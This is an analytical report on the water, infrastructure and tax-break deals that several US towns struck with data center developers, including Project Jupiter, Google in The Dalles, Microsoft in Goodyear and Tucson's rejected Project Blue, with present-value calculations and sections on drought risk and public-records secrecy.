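Mount Pleasant may still recover the cost of its water system because it can collect property tax on Microsoft's campus. Many other places give up much of their property tax on a data center to attract it. A company can then donate $30 million worth of pipes and pumps and save more than that in tax, so the size of the donation doesn't show whether the public gains overall.

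### How to calculate the public balance

The public balance puts everything the public gains and loses into one sum:

**Public balance = (works + fees + taxes received) − (public spending + taxes forgone + capacity given up)**

Public spending includes the cost of running the donated infrastructure and saving to replace it. The value of the capacity given up is what the utility would have to pay to replace it.

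Later payments are worth less than earlier ones, because the public could invest money it has now or use it to pay off debt. Payments of $12 million a year for 30 years add up to $360 million, but at a discount rate of 4 percent they are worth about $208 million today.

"Taxes forgone" are the taxes the public would have collected if it had refused the deal. The amount depends on what the company would have done then. If the company would have gone elsewhere, the public forgoes only the tax on an empty site. If it would have come anyway, the public forgoes the company's full tax bill at normal rates and collects the reduced bill instead.

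Suppose a company donates infrastructure worth $30 million, pays $2 million in connection charges and takes capacity worth $20 million. The town spends $5 million on roads. The company's normal tax bill would be $10 million a year, and the town halves it for 15 years.

| Present value at 4 percent | Company would have gone elsewhere | Company would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Donated works | +$30 million | +$30 million |
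| Connection charges | +$2 million | No difference |
| Taxes received | +$55.6 million | +$55.6 million |
| Public spending | −$5 million | No difference |
| Taxes forgone | Almost nothing | −$111.2 million |
| Capacity given up | −$20 million | No difference |
| **Public balance** | **+$62.6 million** | **−$25.6 million** |

Three items make no difference in the last column because the town would have had them without the deal. The deal is worth accepting if there is at least a 29 percent chance that the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. That chance has to be higher if the town's ordinary rules would have made the company build some of the works anyway.

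### Project Jupiter's $50 million

Project Jupiter is a campus of four data centers under construction in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, for Oracle and OpenAI. The developers, who include BorderPlex Digital Assets, promised $50 million from their tax savings for water and sewer systems in southern Doña Ana County.

New Mexico's gross receipts tax works much like a sales tax and applies to construction. County commissioners approved a draft of Doña Ana County's *Project Participation Agreement* (2025) that September. Under the draft, the state and the county each return to the companies half of the construction tax that goes into their general funds, until October 2035. The companies give the first $50 million of the returned tax back to the county and keep the rest.

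The county must hold the $50 million in a separate fund and spend it only on water and wastewater. It must award $10 million as grants to other local partners, and it alone decides how to use the remaining $40 million.

The commission's chairman finished the negotiations in private and signed the final agreements on October 30. By then the documents had grown from 359 pages to 1,583, according to *Final Project Jupiter agreements grew exponentially* (2025). The $50 million clause appears to have stayed in. The Water & Natural Resources Committee's *Data Centers* (2025), a set of slides for state legislators dated one day before the signing, quotes it almost word for word, and the county has since begun to allocate the money.

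#### Whose tax it is

The slides give an example with $17 billion of construction. The state returns $414 million in tax and the county returns $64 million, a total of $478 million. After contributing $50 million for water, the developers would keep $428 million. About 87 percent of the returned tax comes from the state, so most of the developers' water money also comes from the state. That makes the exchange much better for the county, which gives up $64 million and gains control of $50 million.

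The property tax break is larger. The commissioners authorized up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds, whose main purpose here is to reduce tax. The county nominally owns the site and leases it back to the developers, who fund the project themselves. Project Jupiter (2025) correctly points out in a leaflet that the county spends no taxpayer money and takes on no debt, but an exemption still costs the public money if the project would have come without it.

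The companies will pay $12 million a year for 30 years instead of property tax. That is far more than the $55,427 a year the empty land yields now. But the slides also describe it as a 95 percent reduction, which is consistent with their $21 billion valuation of the completed land and buildings. At the land's current tax rate of about 1.15 percent, the tax on that property would be $241 million a year, and $12 million is 5 percent of that. The public could therefore give up about $229 million a year once the campus is complete, though the buildings would lose value over time. This estimate excludes any tax on the $144 billion of equipment.

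*Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding* (2025) lists how the public bodies will divide the $12 million payment. Gadsden's school district gets 46 percent of the tax on the empty land but will get only 7 percent of the new payment. The district will still receive 32 times as much money as before, but it would be entitled to a much larger share if the project paid the full tax.

| Public body | What it gives up if the project would have come anyway | What it receives |
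|---|---|---|
| State | $414 million in construction tax | The other $414 million |
| County | $64 million in construction tax, and most of its property tax from the site | $212 million in construction tax, $10.8 million a year, and control of the $50 million |
| Three school districts | Most of their property tax from the site | About $1.2 million a year between them |
| Local water utility | Nothing | Just over $3 million approved so far |

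The construction figures are from the slides' example. The county also reduced the project's building permit fees, which lowers another item in the balance.

#### What the county has done with the money

On November 10, 2026, the commissioners approved a little over $3 million for the local utility, the Camino Real Regional Utility Authority, to clean and refurbish three water tanks, according to *Project Jupiter funds to go to CRRUA for water tank improvements* (Salas, 2026). The utility may not have received the money yet. The water system needs this upkeep with or without a data center.

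The county also plans to put $15 million toward a desalination plant, to match up to $25 million from the state (Albuquerque Journal, *Doña Ana County pursues desalination plant following Project Jupiter vote*). The $10 million grant program is further behind, as commissioners were not due to start discussing who could apply and who would choose the projects until November 2026 (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County to discuss $10 million water grant program*). The three plans together account for about $28 million of the $50 million.

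The fund fills only as construction proceeds. At the rates in the slides, it would reach $50 million after about $1.8 billion of construction. The Albuquerque Journal reported that one commissioner linked a $4.2 million rise in gross receipts tax revenue in December 2025 to the start of work. If the whole increase was county tax on the project, it would represent about $260 million of construction.

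The draft offers little protection if the companies build a smaller project. They must repay all the returned tax if they spend less than $350 million on construction by October 2035, but the state and county waive this penalty if spending reaches $400 million at any time after 2027. That $400 million is less than 2.5 percent of the $17 billion in the example. If the companies stopped there, they would owe no penalty, and the water fund would have received only about $11 million.

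Poor reporting could also delay the water fund. In June 2026 the county's economic development director said the project had failed to submit its quarterly job reports (Salas, 2026, *Project Jupiter 'out of compliance' says Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff*). Under the draft, the companies get no state money while those reports are overdue. That pressures the developers to report, but the first $50 million is meant for water, so a delay would hurt the water fund first.

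#### How much water the project takes

The developers agreed to limit the campus to an average of 20,000 gallons a day and a peak of 60,000. They also promised to pay for water and sewer lines to the site. At $10–40 million per MGD, the peak capacity would be worth at most $2.4 million, which is small compared with the $50 million.

The final agreements weakened that limit by applying it only to "potable" water. The assistant county manager said the power plants could use an average of 20,000 gallons a day beyond the limit, but two commissioners insisted that the limit included the plants' use. New Mexico's Office of the State Engineer later put the project's planned use at nearly a million gallons a day. If that much had to come from the public system, replacing the capacity could cost $10–40 million, and the water fund might do little more than replace the water the project takes.

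### Google's tax discount in The Dalles

Google's donation of $28.5 million in water infrastructure to The Dalles came with a tax break. Ehrlich reports that agreements with the city and Wasco County reduce the property tax on Google's data centers by 92 percent. In 2025 Google paid $7.3 million, including a community service fee.

An estimate of the lost tax based on those two numbers would be unreliable, because the fee isn't a property tax and the discount may not apply in the same way to buildings from different years. A sound estimate would have to start from the assessor's value for the exempt property. US accounting rules also require local governments to disclose tax abatements in their audited accounts.

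The $28.5 million of works Google donated is equivalent to about $2.6 million a year at 4 percent interest over the 15 years of the tax break on its two new data centers. If the tax break saves Google more than that each year, it is worth more than the donation. At a tax rate of 1.5 percent, $2.6 million is the tax on about $170 million of property. Amazon's planned campus in Wilmington, Ohio, would cost $4 billion, so the tax break in The Dalles could easily be worth more than the donation.

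The city also has to avoid counting the same money twice. Its consultants' water projections include $3 million a year from Google, about two-fifths of what the company paid in 2025. That money is part of Google's reduced tax payment, so the city shouldn't count it again as a contribution to water.

### Temple's $38.5 million deal

In September 2026, the city council in Temple, Texas, approved a tax break and a $38.5 million infrastructure deal for the developer Rowan's final data center project there (Williams, 2026, *Temple council approves Rowan data center tax break, $38M investment deal*). The total doesn't show who pays, because "infrastructure deal" could mean that Rowan pays for the infrastructure, that the city does, or that Rowan builds it and the city repays Rowan out of future taxes.

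The works add $38.5 million to the public balance if Rowan bears the cost, but subtract $38.5 million if the city pays for works that only the data center needs, a difference of $77 million before the tax break. If Rowan paid at first and was repaid from future taxes, the public would still bear the cost. Temple's deal can therefore count as a $38.5 million gain for the city only if the contract makes Rowan pay without reimbursement.

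### Would the company have come anyway?

Supporters of tax breaks argue that there would be nothing to tax without them. The legislative slides on Project Jupiter list construction tax revenue without the incentive as zero, so everything the state and county keep counts as a gain. The slides show a net gain of $983 million over 30 years, without discounting later payments or subtracting the cost of public services.

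The developers' statements support that view. In their application, they called the choice of location "competitive" and dependent on the bond package, according to the Empowerment Congress of Doña Ana County's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), a local nonprofit's court challenge to the deal. BorderPlex's chairman also threatened to take the project elsewhere if the commissioners didn't approve the incentives that day. But a developer has good reason to say this even if it has already chosen the site.

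However, the New Mexico Economic Development Department (2025) announced BorderPlex's plans in February, while the company was still discussing incentives with state and local governments. The announcement shows that the company was seriously interested in the site, though it could still have left if the talks had failed.

County rules require commissioners to compare how much a project would increase the tax base with and without the bonds. Empowerment Congress of Doña Ana County argues that the application was too incomplete for commissioners to make that comparison, and asks the court to cancel the approvals. If the challenge succeeds, the county could also lose the $50 million, because that money depends on the tax break.

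Legislators also heard about Meta's data center in Los Lunas, New Mexico. The slides show the village's annual gross receipts tax rising from $11 million to $40 million over a decade. The growth is listed as 350 percent, but it is about 264 percent. The village's population also grew by 20 percent, and the figures can't show whether Meta would have come without an incentive. In *Project Jupiter*, a presentation from Empowerment Congress, Maldonado argues that data centers have brought other states limited long-term benefits.

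The best general evidence is *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), in which Upjohn Institute economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies. He concluded that typical incentives decide the location of 2 to 25 percent of the firms that receive them, so at least 75 percent would have made the same choice without the money.

Project Jupiter's incentives are far from typical, so they may well have had more influence, but they also needed more influence to be worth granting. If tax were the only thing at stake, a government should grant a break only when the chance of losing the project without it is at least as large as the share of tax given up. In the slides' example, the public keeps 61 percent of the construction tax, including the water fund, so that part of the deal makes sense if there was at least a 39 percent chance of losing the project. A 95 percent cut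 in property tax would require at least a 95 percent chance. Jobs and local spending would lower these thresholds, while the cost of roads, schools and water would raise them.

The county could also have offered a smaller discount. If the developers had accepted an 80 percent discount, the completed land and buildings would bring in about $48 million a year at the slides' valuation, almost as much as the entire water fund.

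## Who bears the risk of shortage in dry regions?

Money for water infrastructure, like Project Jupiter's $50 million, doesn't guarantee that there will be enough water. A capacity reservation covers only the utility's plants and pipes. The utility also needs a legal right to take the water, and the river or aquifer has to hold enough. A town could have a 10 MGD treatment plant, rights to 8 MGD, and a river that yields only 5 MGD in a bad summer. If a company paid to expand the plant to 12 MGD, the town would still have only 5 MGD that summer and would have to share it with another large customer.

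### Who loses water first

In most of the western United States, users with the oldest rights to river water get their full amount before newer users get anything. The Central Arizona Project (CAP), a canal that brings Colorado River water to Phoenix and Tucson, has junior rights, so its customers are among the first to lose water. AMWUA, an association of Phoenix-area cities, describes the latest federal plan in *Colorado River's New Plan Buys Arizona Time, but It's Not a Solution*. Under the plan, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, and cities' CAP contracts would shrink by 20 percent. AMWUA reads the federal modeling as showing likely cuts of at least 40 percent over the next decade, and it wants cities to prepare for the possibility of no CAP water.

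Permit holders share shortages in the Edwards Aquifer in Texas. In August 2026, Edwards Aquifer Authority's *EAA Declares an Increase to Stage 2 Permit Reductions* (2026) announced a 30 percent cut for everyone in the San Antonio area with a permit to pump more than 3 acre-feet a year, including farms, factories and water utilities. The cut is proportional to the number of days it is in force, so a user with a permit for 100 acre-feet would lose 15 if it lasted half the year. Some level of restriction has applied since March 2022. Farmers can still finish watering a crop they planted before the restrictions began, according to Edwards Aquifer Authority's *NewsDrop September 2023* (2023).

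These rules bind whoever holds the water right, which is often the utility rather than the data center. A utility that loses 30 percent of its supply doesn't have to cut each customer by 30 percent. Under the *2022 Drought Preparedness Plan* (2022) of Goodyear, Arizona, the city manager declares each stage of a drought and chooses the measures. That flexibility is useful in an emergency, but it means neither data centers nor households can tell in advance how much water they would lose.

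A curtailment clause in the contract settles who must use less water during a shortage. Google's contract with The Dalles sets no order of priority. The clause should state what triggers a cut (a reservoir level, for example), how much less the company must then use, and how soon. The data center also needs stored water, or dry chillers and enough electricity to run them, because it can't stop cooling without shutting down its computers. Otherwise, officials would have to choose during a heatwave between closing a site worth billions of dollars and cutting everyone else's water further.

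### People outside the contract

As in The Dalles, private well owners have no contract to enforce. Under the rule of capture in Texas, landowners can generally pump the groundwater beneath their land even if a neighbor's well runs dry. The Edwards Aquifer is regulated more tightly, with a cap on total pumping. Roland Ruiz, general manager of the Edwards Aquifer Authority, said in KSAT's *The impact of billion-dollar data centers in water-stressed Medina County* (2025) that new data centers would bring "a reallocation of the existing water rights," not additional pumping. Officials there knew of eight planned data centers.

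The cap protects the aquifer, and therefore the neighbors' wells, from a new user's demand, but it doesn't keep the water on farms. Ruiz says in Austin Chronicle's *How Data Centers Are Eating Up Rural Texas* that a lot of water once meant for agriculture is moving to cities and industry, and that some farmers have sold their land to data center operators. A farmer who sells may make a lot of money, but a tenant who rented the land or a business that sold seed and equipment to the farm gets none of it.

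A river loses flow when a data center evaporates water that would otherwise have returned to it. The Edwards rules give springs some protection, because low flow at Comal Springs or San Marcos Springs can trigger the cuts. Elsewhere, a river's protection may depend on the minimum flow set in a permit, and that minimum can be too low for fish, as on the Dog River near The Dalles.

### Microsoft's agreement with Goodyear

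Goodyear, west of Phoenix, depends partly on the Colorado River, but Microsoft's first shortage there was of sewer capacity. The company planned five buildings that would use about 1 million gallons of cooling water a day, and at most 5 million, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *Microsoft agrees to make data centers air cooled amid water infrastructure challenges*. In 2019 it agreed to clean its wastewater well enough for the city to reuse it as drinking water, but the water the city supplied was too salty for that to work. As a stopgap, the city accepted up to 500,000 gallons of wastewater a day through a sewer line not intended for industrial waste.

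In March 2023 the council approved a more lasting solution. Microsoft would pay $36 million toward a $90 million expansion of a wastewater plant and could use 1.2 MGD of the plant's capacity. That comes to $30 million per MGD, well within the range Han and colleagues use. The payment replaces the sewage connection charges Microsoft would otherwise have owed, so it isn't all additional money. It covers 40 percent of the cost, which would match Microsoft's pro rata share if the expansion added 3 MGD.

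The deal's most important term in a drought is the requirement that the fourth and fifth buildings use air cooling. The city's attorney said one reason for it was that treating such salty water for reuse would be too expensive. Microsoft (2025) says that its existing Arizona buildings use cooling water for less than 40 percent of the year, when the temperature is above 85°F, and that future ones will use air-cooled chillers.

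If all five buildings had needed equal amounts of water, air cooling in two of them would save about 0.4 MGD on average and 2 MGD at the peak. *New year in Goodyear*, from Know Your Water News, reports that the city's own CAP contract is for 10,742 acre-feet a year and that it leases another 7,000 from the Gila River Indian Community. A 20 percent cut to the contract alone would reduce the city's supply by an average of 1.9 MGD, almost five times the average saving from air cooling. The city also has other sources, including groundwater, which makes up 23 percent of its supply according to the City of Goodyear's *Water Resource Management*. Pumping more groundwater would protect customers for a while, but it would draw down an aquifer that others share.

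#### Costs the city kept

Microsoft is responsible for the infrastructure its campus needs, but some risk has moved to the city. Microsoft's land surrounds a city pumping station with a 750,000-gallon tank, and the company wanted that site. Under the unsigned amendment in the City of Goodyear's *Resolution No. 2024-2417* (2024), Microsoft puts $3,545,459 into escrow for a replacement, and the city pays anything above that. It is fair for the city to pay for the larger tank it wants, but it could also have to pay more for one of the same size. The construction estimate behind the escrow sum, about $3.2 million, was so preliminary that the engineers gave a range of $1.6 million to $6.3 million. At the top of that range, Goodyear would owe $3.2 million more for a same-size replacement.

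Goodyear would also pay to dispose of salty wastewater. The City of Goodyear's *Resolution No. 2026-2526* (2026) contains an agreement to send it to the Palo Verde nuclear power station, which would use it for cooling. The flow would start at 1.7 million gallons a day and could reach 3.3 million. It would include waste from the city's own desalting plants and from "cooling towers of industrial users." That category may not cover Microsoft, because its buildings there evaporate water directly into the incoming air. Goodyear would pay for the connections, additional equipment and upkeep, and for ponds to hold the water when the power station can't take it. The station's operator would bill the city each month by volume and saltiness. The arrangement would free sewage capacity and give the power station an alternative to increasingly expensive treated sewage. If the city doesn't pass the cost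 on to the industries that produce the salty water, its other customers will pay for disposal.

Goodyear has since tightened its rules on water supply. The City of Goodyear's *Water Allocation Policy* describes a policy the council adopted in May 2025 and a later draft ordinance. Under these, a company that wants more water than the city planned for its land must apply to the council, and the city can require it to bring new water from elsewhere. This addresses a gap in the Microsoft deal, in which the company's largest payment was for sewage capacity rather than water supply.

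### Project Blue in Tucson

Tucson turned down a chance to make a developer pay for a different water source. Beale Infrastructure proposed Project Blue, a data center campus on 290 acres southeast of the city. The first phase would have cost $3.6 billion. In June 2025, Pima County agreed to sell the land on the condition that Tucson annex it. Annexation would have allowed the city to supply the water.

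#### Who would have paid

According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, Beale would have designed, built and paid for more than $100 million of reclaimed-water infrastructure, including an 18-mile pipeline and a 30-acre site where water would soak into the aquifer. City manager Timothy Thomure told the television station KGUN 9 that the company would also pay for 2 million gallons per day of capacity beyond its own needs. An early draft would have let the city pay for an even larger pipe, but Beale's attorney said the parties had dropped that option.

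The two planned sites would have used 1,910 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year, or 1.7 million gallons a day. That is about 6 percent of Tucson's reclaimed supply. The city's customers use only about 40 percent of that supply, and the rest refills the aquifer, keeps the Santa Cruz River flowing, or leaves the region. The city said the project wouldn't affect its existing river habitat. Tucson would lose little if the data centers used water that now leaves the region, but it would have less stored for a drought if they used water that would otherwise refill the aquifer.

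Beale also promised to replace all the water it used. It could fund its own projects or pay the city a "water positivity charge," estimated at $750 per acre-foot, on top of normal rates. At full use, the charge would bring in about $1.4 million a year. The charge would rise with inflation, but the price of new water in Arizona could rise faster as the Colorado River shrinks, and each payment would then buy less water than the data centers had used. The draft capped the project's water use and set penalties for exceeding the cap.

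The risk would have been greatest at the start. The first phase could have opened in 2027 and would have used drinking water for cooling for up to two years while Beale finished the pipeline. Cities now expect to lose 20 percent of their CAP water in those years. Beale promised to replace this water too, but conservation projects that save water years later wouldn't help a city through a shortage in 2027.

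#### Why the city refused, and what followed

The council rejected the annexation unanimously in August 2025. Members had doubts about transparency, the long-term effects, and whether the benefits outweighed the costs, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). Nondisclosure agreements had kept most of the terms secret until July, so residents first saw the company's promises only weeks before the vote. Council member Dahl wrote in *Position on Project Blue* that he couldn't "buy the line 'water positive'" and objected to the project's energy use and air pollution.

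The case for accepting was substantial. The City of Tucson had said that Beale's money would bring reclaimed water to the southeast side at least a decade sooner and save ratepayers millions of dollars. Consultants expected the first phase to bring the city $97 million in taxes over 10 years. The city also warned residents in one message that the project might go ahead just outside city limits, where Tucson would have no say.

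That warning has partly come true. Amazon, the expected user, withdrew late in 2025, but Beale bought the land and is looking for other partners (Arizona Daily Star). After the vote, Beale indicated that it could have worked on a plan that used less water (KGUN 9, *Project Blue hints it's not done with Tucson area*). Beale declined to say where it would now get its water (Davis, *Ways Project Blue might find water despite Tucson veto*).

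In 2026 the city found that Beale's contractor had taken 2 acre-feet of drinking water from a hydrant in its service area to control dust at the site. It revoked the meter and demanded the water back. Beale said its contractor had followed the standard procedure.

Tucson's refusal kept about 1.7 MGD of reclaimed water under the city's control and spared it from having to supply the campus with drinking water during a shortage, but the city also gave up the pipeline. If the campus uses air cooling, Tucson will have avoided most of the demand. If Beale pumps groundwater instead, the effects on the aquifer could reach Tucson, which would have no contract limiting them. Later that month the council adopted rules for large water users, as reported in KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations* (2025), but those rules apply only to users the city serves.

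### Rowan's 250 percent offset in Texas

Companies often promise to replace more water than they use. The developer Rowan is building a 300 MW campus called Cinco over the Edwards Aquifer in Medina County. In Rowan Digital Infrastructure's *Local Investment Drives 250% Water Offset at Cinco* (2026), it announced a donation to help farmers replace wasteful irrigation equipment. The money goes through a nonprofit to a program of the Edwards Aquifer Authority. The percentage comes from a simple division:

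**Offset = water saved ÷ water used**

Rowan's announcement gives no water volumes and doesn't state the size of the donation. At a public meeting that Perkins describes in *Go Medina crowd hears data center presentation*, a Rowan representative said Cinco will use air-cooled chillers and a closed loop, which takes about 1.8 million gallons (5.5 acre-feet) to fill and keeps the same water for 10 to 15 years. A 250 percent offset of the fill alone would be 13.8 acre-feet in total.

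Saving that much water could be very cheap. The program pays farmers up to $1,400 per acre-foot saved, according to the Edwards Aquifer Authority's *2026 Conservation Grant Request for Applications* (2026). At that rate, saving 13.8 acre-feet would cost about $19,000, or less if the same equipment keeps saving water in later years. Rowan's actual donation could be much larger, because the company calls its investment significant and will also need some water for employees.

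The cooling system therefore matters far more than the offset. On Han and colleagues' assumptions, 300 MW of computing with cooling towers would use about 3 MGD, or 3,360 acre-feet a year. Offsetting 250 percent of that would require saving 8,400 acre-feet a year, while the Authority's 2026 grants aim to save 100. A campus that uses little water can easily reach a high offset percentage, which would be close to impossible through this program for one that uses a lot.

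#### Whether the saved water stays in the aquifer

The savings come from the same aquifer that supplies Cinco, which is better than restoring a wetland in another river basin. But the Authority's territory also includes Uvalde County, which is outside the San Antonio pool that Cinco is in. Savings in Uvalde County might do less for wells near the campus.

The timing is less exact. Quinbrook, Rowan's owner, expects the savings to begin in 2027 and continue over 10 years, according to its case study *Rowan Digital Infrastructure*. Cinco needs most of its water at startup, possibly before farmers have saved any. This hardly matters for 5.5 acre-feet, but it would for a campus that evaporated water every summer. Irrigation savings would still come in the growing season, when such a campus would need them.

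The saved water may not stay underground. According to the Edwards Aquifer Authority's *Manage My Groundwater Permit*, a farmer who installs efficient equipment can ask the Authority to convert the saved part of an irrigation right into one that others can buy and use for other purposes. Farmers who take a grant promise not to apply for this conversion for five years. After that, if the Authority's board agrees, a farmer could sell the water to a city or another data center while Rowan still counted it as saved.

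Drought also complicates the calculation. When the Authority cuts permits by 30 percent, a farmer with better sprinklers may use the efficiency to save the crop and still pump everything the reduced permit allows, so the aquifer gains nothing extra. For farmers who can finish a planted crop without cuts, better equipment reduces pumping even in a drought, because they pump according to what the crop needs. An accurate offset calculation would compare metered pumping before and after the upgrade, adjust for weather and permit cuts, and count only water that nobody else can pump.

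Larger schemes that replace groundwater with river water are least reliable when the river is low. In Arizona, a state-created district replaces groundwater that new suburbs pump, and has 77,141 acre-feet a year of supplies on paper. *More Elusive Than Ever* finds that Colorado River shortages are likely to cut half of those supplies year after year.

### Written priorities in Spain and Malaysia

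Spain's national water law ranks users by purpose. Unless a river basin's plan sets a different order, towns come first, followed in order by irrigation, electricity generation and other industry. The town category includes industries that use little water and are connected to a town's network. In Aragon, where Amazon runs several data centers, a data center that uses little water from a municipal supply could therefore rank alongside households, while a large campus with its own water concession would normally rank behind farmers. The state can also expropriate a concession for a higher-ranking use, but whoever benefits has to compensate the holder, so a company that loses its water doesn't necessarily bear the whole cost.

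Singapore has a claim on the main river in Johor, a Malaysian state that has become a data center hub. Under a 1962 agreement, it can take up to 250 million imperial gallons a day (about 300 million US gallons) from the Johor River until 2061, for 3 Malaysian cents per thousand gallons. Singapore also paid for the Linggiu Reservoir upstream, which releases water in dry weather to keep seawater away from the intakes. In 2025, Malaysia's regulator introduced a separate, higher water price for data centers, which makes them contribute more to the system but gives them no claim on the river ahead of Singapore's. Linggiu shows how an outside buyer can pay for storage to make its own supply more reliable, but the reservoir still fell to about a fifth of its capacity in 2016.

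### What helps in a drought year

| Remedy | Effect in a drought | Who pays in the cases on record |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed water | Fairly reliable, since homes keep producing sewage; may leave less for rivers | Microsoft in Quincy; Beale would have paid in Tucson |
| Underground storage | Helps only if the utility stored water in wetter years | Google built the system in The Dalles; the city runs it |
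| Leak repair | Frees water every day until new leaks appear | Amazon has pledged money in Louisiana |
| Dry cooling | Removes most of the demand, but needs more electricity in hot weather | The company |
| Seasonal limits with tanks | Reduces demand on the hottest days until the tanks are empty | The developer in Middlesex Township |

Dry cooling is the simplest way to protect a town, because the town doesn't have to find, store or ration water for the data center. But dry cooling uses more electricity, and some of the power stations that supply it need cooling water of their own. Reclaimed water suits a campus that has to evaporate some water, provided the backup supply isn't the town's drinking water, which it was in Quincy in 2021.

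Storage and leak repair help other customers more, but only if the utility doesn't promise the extra water to someone else. A seasonal limit costs the utility almost nothing and works well in a short heatwave. In a multi-year drought like the one over the Edwards Aquifer, the operator also has to find a time to refill its tanks.

### When company money leaves a town more secure

A company can leave a dry town better off than if it had never come. Suppose a town's customers need 8 MGD, its river supplies only 7 MGD in a drought, and a new data center needs another 1 MGD for cooling.

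| What the company pays for | Town's shortage in a drought |
|---|---|
| No data center | 1 MGD |
| Pipes to its own site | 2 MGD |
| Dry cooling, so it needs almost no water | 1 MGD |
| 1 MGD of reclaimed water for itself | 1 MGD |
| 2 MGD of reclaimed water, half of it for parks and factories | None |

In the last case, the parks and factories stop using 1 MGD of drinking water, which covers the whole shortage. Beale's offer to Tucson was similar because it included 2 MGD of spare pipeline capacity, and the city had reclaimed water to fill it.

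The gain depends on conditions that a council can put in the contract. The recycling plant has to be ready before the data center starts to use much water, or the town will be more exposed to shortage in the meantime. The plant has to use sewage that no river or downstream town relies on. The parks and factories have to connect, so someone must pay for their pipes as well. The company should also cover its share of the plant's running costs and accept a clause that curtails its water use if the plant fails.

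The town then has to leave some of the new supply unused. If it approves enough new houses to use the 1 MGD it gained, it will be 1 MGD short again in the next drought, with more people depending on the same river.

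## What can residents find out before a deal is approved?

Council members need to know what the company wants before they can negotiate conditions like these, and residents can push for them only if they find out before the vote. Court cases led officials in The Dalles, Oregon, and Botetourt County, Virginia, to release Google's water figures, but only after they had approved the deals.

### How the details stay private

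Secrecy usually starts with a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), in which a utility or local government promises not to reveal what a company tells it. The Western Virginia Water Authority signed one for Google's project around March 11, 2024, more than 15 months before Botetourt County announced that Google had bought land there. The Roanoke Rambler reported that county staff used the code name "Project Raspberry," so a resident who searched public records for "Google" could easily have missed the project.

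A search is even harder when a company signs through a subsidiary. The Authority's contract is with Helio Capital, and the main text does not mention Google. In Lima, Ohio, the council voted to sell water for a data center without naming the company.

NDAs have long been common in economic development, but Mike McEvoy, the Authority's executive director, says in WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) that Google's was the first to continue after a project became public. Megan Rhyne, who runs the Virginia Coalition for Open Government, told the station that confidentiality terms now appear in contracts much more often.

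Section 31 of the Authority's contract is an example. If someone requests records that Helio considers confidential, the Authority must promptly tell Helio and give it copies of the relevant documents. If Helio wants the records withheld, the Authority must help it claim any exemption that applies, and Helio pays the legal costs. The clause also protects confidential information in the studies Google is paying for, including the one on the whole region's future water supply.

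All of this applies only as far as Virginia law allows. The contract is labeled on its front page as containing trade secrets, but such a label doesn't exempt a record from disclosure, according to a state advisory opinion listed in the Virginia Coalition for Open Government's *Proprietary Information*. Officials need a specific exemption in the law to withhold a record.

### What secrecy protects

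Google's main argument for secrecy is competition. In The Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret*, a Google senior director argues that water figures could reveal the project's size, design and planned expansions. Secrecy also helps a company before it buys land, because a seller who knows the buyer is Google can ask for a higher price. Security is a good reason to withhold drawings of pumps and valves, but an attacker would gain little from knowing how many gallons a site uses.

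The competition argument is weak for the first phase in Botetourt County. On Han and colleagues' assumptions, 2 MGD of peak capacity could serve 80 MW of computing with cooling towers, 200 MW with dry coolers and a summer spray, or 400 MW of the most heat-tolerant servers. A competitor could not work out the project's size from that figure without already knowing the cooling design. Google also disclosed the size in January 2026, when it applied for a state permit for three buildings totaling about 921,000 square feet, JoJack reported.

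The argument is stronger for the possible increase to 8 MGD, which shows how far Google might expand. Google's sustainability reports list how much water each site has used, but past use doesn't reveal future plans. The region also most needs to know about those plans, because the expansion would require a new water source.

Officials worry that companies will go elsewhere if they can't keep such information private. John Hull, who leads the Roanoke area's economic development partnership, told WVTF that NDAs build trust by protecting a company's information "up until the point of public action." By that standard, the Authority should have released the volumes by the time its board voted.

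There is little evidence that disclosure drives companies away. Hillsboro, Prineville and Boardman, Oregon, host data centers and readily release large customers' water use, according to The Daily Astorian's *The Dalles settles public records lawsuit over Google’s data centers* (2022). Google also went ahead in The Dalles after the city released the company's water use figures. But Google had already invested heavily there, and a company still choosing between towns might be more cautious.

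### Who sued whom in The Dalles

On September 24, 2021, The Oregonian asked The Dalles how much water it had supplied to Google's subsidiary Design LLC in 2020. The city refused, calling the figure a trade secret. The newspaper appealed to the county's district attorney, who ordered the city to release the records. On October 29, the city sued to block their release, according to *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

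Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022) lists the city as the plaintiff, and Oregonian reporter Mike Rogoway and the newspaper's owner as the defendants. A local account, Peterson's *City of TD Votes to Settle suit with The Oregonian*, instead says that The Oregonian sued the city. The confusion may come from the settlement, which notes that each side had asked the court for an order against the other.

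The city council approved the water deal ten days after suing. Its members had access to Google's figures, but residents didn't. Councilor Dan Richardson said that releasing some of the numbers would reassure people, but added that "the people that do need to know them do know them" (Parks, *The Dalles approves controversial water deal with Google*, 2021). Residents therefore had to trust the council's judgment, which no outside expert could check.

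The two sides settled in December 2022. The city agreed to release Google's annual water use for 2012 through 2021, and for later years on request. It also agreed to pay $53,173 for the newspaper's legal costs. Google promised to cover that sum and the city's own costs of $106,000.

Google's payments spared local taxpayers the cost of defending the company's secret, but also gave the city little financial reason to stop fighting. Tim Gleason, a former journalism dean at the University of Oregon, told The Daily Astorian that private funding of such a case "distorts the entire public process." Mayor Richard Mays said the city gave in because Google had changed its position, which suggests that the company largely decided when residents could see the city's records.

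The figures showed that Google's share of the city's water had grown rapidly. But the settlement covers only annual totals for all of Google's meters combined, and the city can still argue that individual readings are trade secrets. Residents can calculate that Google used an average of 1.19 million gallons a day in 2024, but not how much it used on the hottest day. If its peak use were twice its average, it would need capacity of about 2.4 million gallons a day. If the peak were 4.5 times the average, it would need about 5.4 million.

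The newspaper's request also covered only past water use. Even if the city had answered it before the vote, residents wouldn't have known how much more water Google wanted for its new data centers.

### The Western Virginia records

The Western Virginia Water Authority's board voted on its two contracts on September 10, 2025. The day before, the Authority still hadn't released the final version of its contract with the county, The Roanoke Rambler reported. The Authority's news release after the vote didn't include water volumes, and when it later released the contracts, it blacked out the volumes.

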